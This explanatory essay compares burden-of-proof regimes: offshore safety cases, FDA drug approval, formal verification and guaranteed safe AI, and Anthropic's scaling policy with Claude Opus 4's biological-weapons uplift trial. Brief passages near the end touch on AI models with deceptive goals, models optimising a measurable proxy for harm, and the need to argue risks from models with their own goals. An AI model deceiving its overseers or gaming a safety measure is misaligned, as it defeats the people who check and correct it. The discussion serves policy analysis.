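In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that arguing for a system's safety, as a safety case does, invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and explain away the rest. Engineers who must show that an aircraft is safe may read a history of small leaks as proof that leaks are harmless. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised her worry that regulators develop the same bias because they read the evidence in the order and terms the applicant has chosen, and end up sharing the applicant's view when they should be attacking it.

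Some people who favour safety cases support the criticism. Haddon-Cave called many safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject some of the usual objections but accept this one as credible. Peter Ladkin asked on the mailing list why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs on behalf of the American aviation regulator didn't suffer badly from it. That was a good question in 2014, but it is weaker since the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing employees acting for the regulator had done much of the certification work on that aircraft.

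Wilkinson replies to Leveson that the British and Australian offshore regimes rely on rigorous challenge by the regulator for this reason, and that she gives it too little attention. He thinks such challenge requires a regulator with enough skill, standing and pay to attract good people. The Nimrod had an independent adviser too, but independence does little if the reviewer doesn't read the reports. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose warnings the Military Aviation Authority repeats, observed that organisations recognise the skill of writing a safety case but often overlook the skill of criticising one. A former railway inspector said in evidence to Cullen that auditors tended to check whether a company was complying with its accepted safety case, and seldom asked whether the case itself was any good.

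Another remedy is to have somebody argue against the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, wanted the armed forces to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", and praised the "Mr Awkward at the back of the room" who asks difficult questions. An organisation can go further and pay a second team to show that the system is unsafe, so that its bias counteracts the first team's. Such a team would have had a good start in looking for fire risks on the Nimrod, since crews already knew that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage. But a determined critic can always find something, so somebody still has to decide which objections matter.

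Writers of safety cases can also record their doubts as defeaters and answer them one by one, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in their method Assurance 2.0. This makes gaps visible to a reviewer, but that may achieve little. BAE's reports on the Nimrod recorded the fatal hazard as open, and the project team and QinetiQ approved the work anyway. Offshore, a Level 1 issue note also records a doubt, but the operator has to deal with it before HSE will accept the safety case.

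### Do safety-case regimes prevent accidents?

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published figures for the North Sea don't support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show whether it changed the accident rate. Minor injuries are common enough to measure, but companies with few of them are not reliably good at preventing explosions.

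Major disasters are too rare to show whether the new regulations reduced their rate. If a disaster like Piper Alpha happened once every 30 years on average before the regulations, and the regulations had no effect, the chance of 30 years without another would still be e⁻¹, or 37%. By the rule of three, it would take 90 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all.

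HSE tried to get round this by using estimates of risk. It selected 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures, and compared the expected number of deaths before and after the operators' planned improvements. The total fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The figures come from the operators' own models, and the operators needed HSE to accept the safety cases that contained them. Some of the improvements had not yet been made, and HSE had no comparison group of platforms outside the regime. HSE was also evaluating its own regulations, though it acknowledged that other influences had probably contributed to the reduction.

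Nine of the 21 companies the Aberdeen researchers asked said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned the researchers' questionnaire, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. Their confidence is weak evidence of safety, since the Nimrod's safety case had also made people confident. Almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company.

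A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the claim that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies were thinking about their operations this systematically for the first time. The review found mixed opinions about the effect on safety culture, and one or two suggestions that the cost could make an installation uneconomic to run.

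Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work on safety cases, but they say the evidence that safety cases are valuable is poor. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews, and little of that literature was systematic or empirical. A controlled comparison would require a company to pay for the same assurance work twice, which they don't expect managers to approve. They point out that most other safety methods have the same problem. A regulator needs to know whether safety cases work better than an alternative such as detailed mandatory standards, and nobody has good data on that either.

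The issue notes are more direct evidence because they led operators to make physical changes to their platforms. HSE suspects an equal or greater effect comes earlier, when a company that expects hard questions looks for hazards itself, but it has found no easy way to measure this.

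## Medicines: the maker's burden of proof and the cost of delay

Medicines show the benefits and drawbacks of a strict burden of proof more clearly than oil platforms do, because companies bring out many drugs and researchers can test each one on thousands of patients before it goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results are good enough. Congress gave it that power in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a disaster.

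### Elixir sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Under a 1906 law, the government could act only against medicines already on sale, and it bore the burden of proof. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes Banbar, a diabetes "cure" of milk sugar and horsetail that some patients took instead of insulin. To remove it, the FDA had to prove that the maker intended to defraud people. The maker produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched a sample of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

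In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. More than 100 people died. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, so the mixture's safety was untested rather than unverifiable. The owner insisted that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", and he was right that the company had made the mixture it intended to make.

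FDA inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. They could legally seize the product only because "elixir" implies alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law.

The 1938 Act required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling, so Junod describes approval as the default. A company with weak evidence could therefore sell its drug if no official read the application in time.

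### Thalidomide and "substantial evidence"

In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts how Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it despite intense pressure from the company. She objected to the limited clinical evidence, especially the lack of data on long-term toxicity. By autumn 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually came to light worldwide. The FDA found 17 in the United States, where the company had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without approval.

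Kelsey's refusal protected people from a hazard that foreign officials did not identify until a year later. ALARP can't do that, because it covers only hazards that somebody has already thought of. But the decisive evidence came from harm to children born in other countries, where the drug was on sale. A checklist of standard tests might not have worked as well as Kelsey's general objection because, as *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out, rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most, bear young without defects even if they receive thalidomide during pregnancy.

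The 1962 amendments abolished automatic approval. They kept the FDA's existing power to refuse a drug if the agency had "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe" (statute quoted in OpenJurist's *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*). They also required companies to show that a drug works. Thalidomide's harm had nothing to do with whether it worked, but Senate hearings had already exposed how companies tested their products. An FDA lawyer recalled that a company would hand out samples and get back letters such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine".

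Congress required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Junod reports that lawyers consider this a fairly low standard of proof, since Congress could have demanded a preponderance of the evidence. The law is still demanding, because the evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In practice this meant comparing treated patients with a control group, assigning patients to groups at random, and deciding in advance what would count as success. Congress left the details to experts, and by 1970 the FDA had written them into rules.

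### Drugs already on sale

The new burden also applied to about 4,000 drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Makers got two years to collect evidence that these drugs worked. Expert panels then examined some 16,500 claims made for them. According to the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson*, 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs were effective for every use their makers claimed.

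Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts to remove the others, and a separate hearing for every drug would have overwhelmed the agency. The FDA therefore refused a hearing to any company that could not offer at least some evidence from controlled studies, and the Supreme Court upheld the approach. By 1984, the agency had completed 98% of the review and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

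The remaining 2% have taken another four decades. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on a hormone combination whose original docket number dates from 1976. A few cases are still open, and the makers gain from every year of delay because their drugs may stay on sale until the FDA decides. The British offshore regime avoided this by setting a deadline. Legislators who impose a new burden of proof on AI developers would likewise have to choose whether to set a deadline for models already in use.

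### What waiting costs

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account by critics of the agency, calls Peltzman (1973) the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. The economist Sam Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how many new drugs companies would introduce each year, and compared the model's predictions with what happened after the amendments. Introductions had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16.

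The comparison can't show how much of the fall the amendments caused, because the thalidomide disaster itself gave doctors and companies everywhere reason for caution and led other countries to tighten their own rules. Part of the fall was also intended, since the law was meant to keep ineffective drugs off the market. If a third of the earlier drugs were ineffective, removing that share would cut 40 a year to about 27. This estimate is rough, because the FDA's review also covered new versions of old drugs, but it leaves a sizeable part of the fall to 16 unexplained. The cost of trials may account for some of the rest. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphaned" drugs to this period, when the law began to require rigorous and expensive trials. If a disease is rare, a company has to recover that expense from few patients.

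Delay also kills people. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, a two-year wait leads to 10,000 deaths. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA gives these deaths too little weight because nobody can identify the victims, who lie in an "invisible graveyard", whereas the victims of a bad drug appear in the newspapers. This is a good argument about the agency's incentives, but it is an incomplete way of counting deaths because it starts from a drug that we now know works. Suppose ten drugs are waiting for approval and only one works. If all ten are released, the one that works saves 5,000 people a year, but if each of the others kills 600 a year, through side effects or by replacing a better treatment as Banbar did, more people die than if we had waited. If each kills 200, fewer die, and without trials nobody knows which case applies.

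According to the FDA's own history, the debate about delay died down after 1992, when companies began paying fees to fund faster reviews. But faster reviews can recover only part of the lost time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the system's main cost is the experiments done before the agency's decision.

### Choosing the error rate

The usual rule for drug trials allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculate which rate would do the least harm overall. That rate is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

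A trial produces a score, which is the difference between treated and untreated patients divided by its standard error. For a worthless drug, the score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For a drug that works, it varies around some higher number d, which grows with the square root of the number of patients. The regulator approves the drug if the score z exceeds a cut-off. Let R be the harm of wrongly refusing a good drug divided by the harm of wrongly approving a bad one, multiplied by the prior odds that the drug works. A score of z multiplies those odds by e^(dz − d²/2), so approval does less expected harm than refusal when R × e^(dz − d²/2) is greater than 1. Solving for z gives the cut-off:

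z* = d/2 − ln(R)/d

This is the same comparison of benefit and loss as in p* = B/L, applied after a trial. Suppose d is 3 and, before the trial, the drug has an even chance of working.

| Rule | Cut-off | Worthless drugs approved | Good drugs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 1.96 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Deadly disease, wrong refusal 10 times as harmful (R = 10) | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
| Mild disease, wrong refusal a tenth as harmful (R = 0.1) | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |

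For the deadly disease, the usual rule does more than four times as much expected harm as the best cut-off.

An earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows where the real figures come from. It rates harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm of untreated need is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, and the harm of a bad drug is 0.07 for both. The two kinds of error are almost equally bad for prostate cancer, so the strict 1.2% comes mainly from a larger trial. Because millions of men have the disease, it is worth testing the drug on 2,414 patients in each group, which makes both errors rare. The best trial for pancreatic cancer has only 1,027 in each group, because the model includes the harm to everyone who waits while the trial recruits.

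The calculation's weak point is its prior, the assumed chance that a drug works. If that chance rises from 50% to 60% for a pancreatic cancer drug, the best false-approval rate rises to 51.2%, which means approving the drug even if treated patients did slightly worse than the others. The prior would also change with the rule, since companies would have more reason to submit useless drugs if a quarter of them passed. The FDA has been cautious about moving in this direction. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) reports that the first approach in the agency's draft guidance is still to calibrate the criteria for a trial's success to the false-approval rate.

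### Approval with conditions

Regulators can also reduce the harm caused by delay in other ways. Testing proceeds in stages, from a few healthy volunteers to large groups of patients, so the number of people at risk grows with the evidence. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company then has to confirm the benefit after sales begin. The FDA accepts a different measure of success in these cases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign that its faster programmes use a looser statistical threshold.

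The FDA can also restrict who uses a drug. In 1998 it approved thalidomide to treat a complication of leprosy, under a programme that required registered prescribers, pregnancy tests and contraception. It knew which harm it had to prevent and could identify the patients at risk.

Drug makers often fail to complete the studies they are required to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had completed 26. A company that is already selling its drug has little to gain from a study that might end the sales. If approval expired unless the results arrived, the company would again have a strong reason to finish the study.

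The FDA can still remove a drug when the evidence turns against it. *US postmarketed drug removals* counts 78 withdrawals between 1955 and 2026.

### An FDA for AI?

Supporters of drug-style approval for AI value the incentives it would give companies. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug makers produce evidence and obey the law because they can't sell their products otherwise, whereas technology companies treat fines as a routine expense. In May 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said AI models should be released once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that followed in June expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

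The government nevertheless used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to shut down its model Claude Fable for weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes an FDA for AI, complained in July that nobody knew what would make the model safe enough to release. Anthropic therefore bore the burden of proof without knowing what standard it had to meet. Cato considered even a formal licensing system better, because a regulator would have to give technical reasons and allow appeals.

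Approval works well for AI products with a narrow use. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for the most advanced models, notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has one job, and testers can count its mistakes.

Drug approval relies on several features that general-purpose models lack. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug is a fixed molecule, while developers and customers can keep modifying a model. A failed drug does no harm on the shelf, but somebody can steal an unreleased model, so a check just before sale may come too late. Toxicologists also have long experience of how drugs damage the liver or the heart, whereas AI testers have to imagine many of the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI, but they think the testing methods and institutions would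 have to develop first. They also warn against imposing the harshest restrictions just because somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

Better institutions would still face the statistical problem. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that strikes 1 in 10,000, but doctors will see cases once the drug is on sale, and the FDA can withdraw it after a limited number of injuries. Regulators might have no smaller cases to learn from before an AI-enabled epidemic, and nobody could recover copies of the model as inspectors recovered the elixir. The cut-off formula also stops being useful when a test barely distinguishes a safe model from a catastrophic one, because d is then close to zero and ln(R)/d becomes enormous. The regulator's decision then depends only on whether R is above or below 1, not on the test result.

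The case for a lenient standard also depends on who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a drug that will probably fail, because the same patient benefits if it works. Since 1962, American law has generally required drug trials to get participants' consent. Users of an AI model can accept its risks for themselves, but an epidemic started with the model's help would also kill people who had never used it.

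## Mathematical proof as the required evidence

Test drives and drug trials can only establish an upper limit on how often something goes wrong. For some software, engineers can use formal verification to prove that a particular kind of failure never happens. They write the requirement as a specification in a precise mathematical language, then prove that the program meets it for every possible input.

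### A proof about a payment cap

Suppose the invoice agent may pay out at most €10,000 a day, and this program handles each payment request:

```
if total + amount <= 10000:
    total = total + amount
    pay(amount)
```

The specification is that the total never exceeds 10,000. The total starts each day at 0, so the specification holds at the start of the day. If it holds before a request, it also holds afterwards, because the program either refuses the request and leaves the total unchanged, or pays after checking that the new total is at most 10,000. The specification therefore holds after any number of requests of any size, which no amount of testing could show.

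Proofs about useful programs are too long for people to check reliably, so a computer checks each step. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

The agent could still pay out too much. If someone enters a refund as a request for −€5,000, the total drops to −€5,000 and the agent can then pay out €15,000. The theorem is still true, because the specification covers only the total. The proof also assumes the total can be any whole number, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. If the program counts in cents, a request for €21,474,836.47 passes the check once the agent has made one payment. Another program at the company may also be able to pay suppliers without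 being subject to the cap.

### seL4 and CompCert

Researchers have verified much larger programs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs on a computer can do. In 2009, a team in Australia finished proving that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years.

That proof was about the C code, which a compiler must translate into machine instructions before a computer can run it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, point out that an incorrect compiler can undermine a verified kernel. Their tool generated random C programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the makers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently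 mistranslated others. One version of the popular compiler GCC mistranslated a test of whether 1 is greater than 255, so the test returned true. The method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. However, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs had failed together much more often.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that produced wrong code in the unverified part that reads the source program. Two more bugs produced instructions containing numbers too large for the processor, because the formal description of the processor left out a size limit. The main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues then found no case where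 the early 2011 development version produced wrong code, although they spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. CompCert was also the only compiler in which they found no bugs in the middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster.

Later experience fits this pattern. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the problems in CompCert were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which prints the instructions. Ordinary compilers still have bugs in the middle stage. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in the GCC and LLVM compilers from 72 hours of automated testing, 26 of them in that stage. The totals aren't comparable with CompCert's, since GCC and LLVM do far more.

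### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although their search covered those protocols and took more than eight months. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

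Many of the bugs came from false assumptions. The algorithms in the Chapar system assume a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that can lose or repeat messages. The specification of another system, IronFleet, did not require it to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed verification.

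IronFleet's build tool also had a bug that made it treat missing evidence as success. The tool ran a prover on each file and read its report. If the prover crashed, the report began with a line showing zero errors and recorded the crash only later. The tool stopped reading after the first line, so when the prover crashed, it passed any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that verifiers report failure whenever anything goes wrong. This strict default does little harm, since a developer can usually fix the tool and run it again.

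A proof covers the program as the engineers have modelled it, and assumes that the specification is right, the environment behaves as described and the tools work. Bloomfield and Rushby think identifying the right assumptions about the environment is often the most fault-prone part of the job. A proof does narrow the search for bugs. The faulty components Fonseca and colleagues identified typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a test kit aimed at such components detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

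### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for what AI systems do in the world. Once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability, they would put the burden of proof on its developer. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

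Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical tank. The world model describes how the temperature responds to each setting, and the specification requires the temperature to stay below 50°C. The verifier checks each setting before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand how the AI chose it.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, and a plan provably meets the specification for n steps, then it does so in reality with a probability of at least

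(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. Guaranteeing 99% for a year would need an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. If the only evidence for that ε is a record of correct predictions, then by the rule of three the record must span 300 years without an error.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes the same complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Moving the problem can still help, because engineers may have good physical reasons to trust a model of a tank and can reuse it for the next AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues would also give approval for limited periods, monitor whether events match the model, and switch to a simpler backup system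 when they don't.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can model the parts of the world that matter most. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. It is enough to know that the tank's temperature will stay below 50°C, without having to predict the exact figure.

Hatfield-Dodds says that proving every sequence from a DNA-making machine safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that nobody has to simulate a human body, because a virus can't infect anyone if none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. Ammann accepts that this test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system built on it is too hard for current capabilities. One reader commenting on *In response to critiques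 of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and another asked how anyone would build one of human psychology.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a range of human behaviour, and that the AI system would have to be safe for all of it. This might work for a car that has to keep its distance from pedestrians. But almost any chatbot message might lead someone to do harm, so a verifier that allowed for every possible human reaction would block nearly every message. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids.

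AI systems could learn world models from data instead. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that such a system can predict accurately and still make unsafe decisions because of errors in its observations, memory or planning.

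Harm is also hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. If a rule forbids only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, a verifier needs a reliable way to read its beliefs. An easily measured substitute can fail once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a definition of harm too. That is true, but human judges can grade a chatbot's answers with a rough definition, while a proof needs a precise one. Their better reply is that verification can start with narrow requirements, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

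The third difficulty is size. According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Supporters would mostly verify the network's output instead of the network itself. Another option is to replace the network with code that can be verified. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted its method as ordinary code, and a verifier proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't expect it to match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some unverified systems will remain in use.

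### Rice's theorem and the impossible standard

Some people argue that a demand for proof is mathematically impossible to meet. They often cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it.

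No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever pays out more than €10,000. Suppose one could. An engineer could take any program Q, disable its payments, and write a new program that runs Q and then pays out €20,000. The new program would exceed the €10,000 limit exactly when Q finishes. Checking it would therefore show whether Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

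Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the payment cap. Engineers can also choose to build systems that are easy to verify. A strict rule that covers all programs can reject every unsafe one, but it will also reject some safe ones, because otherwise it would be the perfect test that the theorem rules out. For the same reason, a lenient rule that never rejects a safe program will accept some unsafe ones.

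The theorem doesn't apply to a language model that gives one answer of limited length to a prompt of limited length. Such a model always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But with 100,000 possible word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts that are 1,000 fragments long. For general-purpose models, the practical obstacles are the number of possible prompts and the lack of a specification.

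Tegmark proposes a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares it to the law on medicines. But drug makers can meet their legal standard with clinical trials, without a mathematical proof.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, the amount of work a proof required was a good reason not to demand one. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and hoped that AI would do much of it. By late 2026, AI systems could produce long proofs of major open problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, that month, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

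AI can also write verified code. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI systems have since proved the open problems of autumn 2026, so a developer can no longer easily cite the work involved as a reason not to verify a payment cap.

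The specification is still the hard part. A mathematician who states a conjecture has written down exactly what to prove, and Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications for their tasks. Developers who want safe software have to write their own, and an AI system can then prove something useless. Fonseca and colleagues found an example in human-written code. A check in a Chapar program should have tested whether a photo had arrived, but it tested a condition that the program had just established, so it could never fail. They recommend deliberately adding bugs to a program to see whether verification catches them. AI systems could do this easily, but people would still have to decide which behaviour counts as a bug.

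### Verification Coverage

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a standard that a developer can meet without a mathematical proof. They would authorise particular uses of a model instead of the model itself, and they accept clinical trials, crash statistics and institutional review as well as formal proof. They argue that people need not understand a model's internals before using it, since patients rely on surgeons without a theory of how surgeons' brains work. However, they accept that inspecting internals may be the most direct way to detect deceptive goals.

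Their measure, Verification Coverage, gives each use a 1 or a 0 on six components. The invoice agent might score as follows:

| Component | Question | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the authorised task? | 1: it handles only invoices |
| Verifier strength | Can somebody check the outputs? | 1: a clerk compares them with orders |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect later failures? | 1: the firm audits payments monthly |
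| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | 1: the firm |
| Contestability | Can affected people appeal? | 1: suppliers can dispute a payment |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set triggers for withdrawal? | 0: nobody has chosen any |

The overall score is the lowest of the six scores, so the agent gets 0 and the firm isn't allowed to use it, even though the average is 0.83. A strong result on one component can't make up for a missing one. The firm can also see from the six scores what to repair, which in this case might take an afternoon.

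If no method can check a system's outputs, verifier strength is 0 and the use fails, as Konrad and colleagues intend. A named person could still use the system for advice, but the system could not make important decisions by itself.

The scores are cruder than a probability. A 1 means a component is present and sufficiently documented, and somebody has to decide what is sufficient. The Nimrod's safety case was well documented in places but still wrong about the aircraft. The minimum rule could also be expensive. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices, only 62 of which had documents containing a prospective study to monitor the device after release. If the rule required such a study, the other 630 would fail, however well they work, until their makers produced one.

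## Anthropic's scaling policy: the duty to rule out danger, 2023 to 2026

The law required oil companies and drug makers to argue for safety. AI developers faced no such law in 2023, so the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published that September was voluntary. It is a framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union also built on these frameworks.

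### Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to pause

The policy paired capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold was the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its ordinary models needed ASL-2, and a model that could give that kind of help needed ASL-3. Anthropic promised that if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached a threshold, it would pause development and release until it could.

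Such a rule needs a default for inconclusive tests. Anthropic took on the burden of proof. From October 2024, under version 2.0, it had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, which is known as ruling out, and apply the stronger safeguards if it couldn't. If somebody had to show that a model had reached the threshold before the stronger safeguards applied, an ambiguous model would go on sale with the weaker ones.

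Version 1.0 had been more specific, fixing the tests in advance and requiring them to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin, because its methods couldn't confidently predict what a larger model would do. Version 2.0 dropped the figure and called for informal estimates. Within a year, Anthropic had run into a requirement that it couldn't verify it had met. It relaxed the requirement and continued training, judging that the shortfall posed minimal risk.

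The promise to pause also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to act.

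For automated AI research, Anthropic's policy required a written argument as well as safeguards. Version 2.1, from March 2025, defined a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with goals of their own and explained how it had reduced them. This was a kind of safety case, because it had to show that a strong model was safe, whereas ruling out danger means arguing that a model is too weak to pose it.

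### Claude Opus 4 and the biological-weapons threshold

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It used them because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the biological-weapons threshold, though it hadn't concluded that the model had. It had ruled out this possibility for every earlier model.

Anthropic's system card, which describes the model and its tests, reports a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders then scored the plans. Anthropic removed the models' safeguards for the trial.

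| Help available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model | 42% ± 11 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 |

The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped, but it does little to show how much. People with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, but at the extremes of the two margins the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12).

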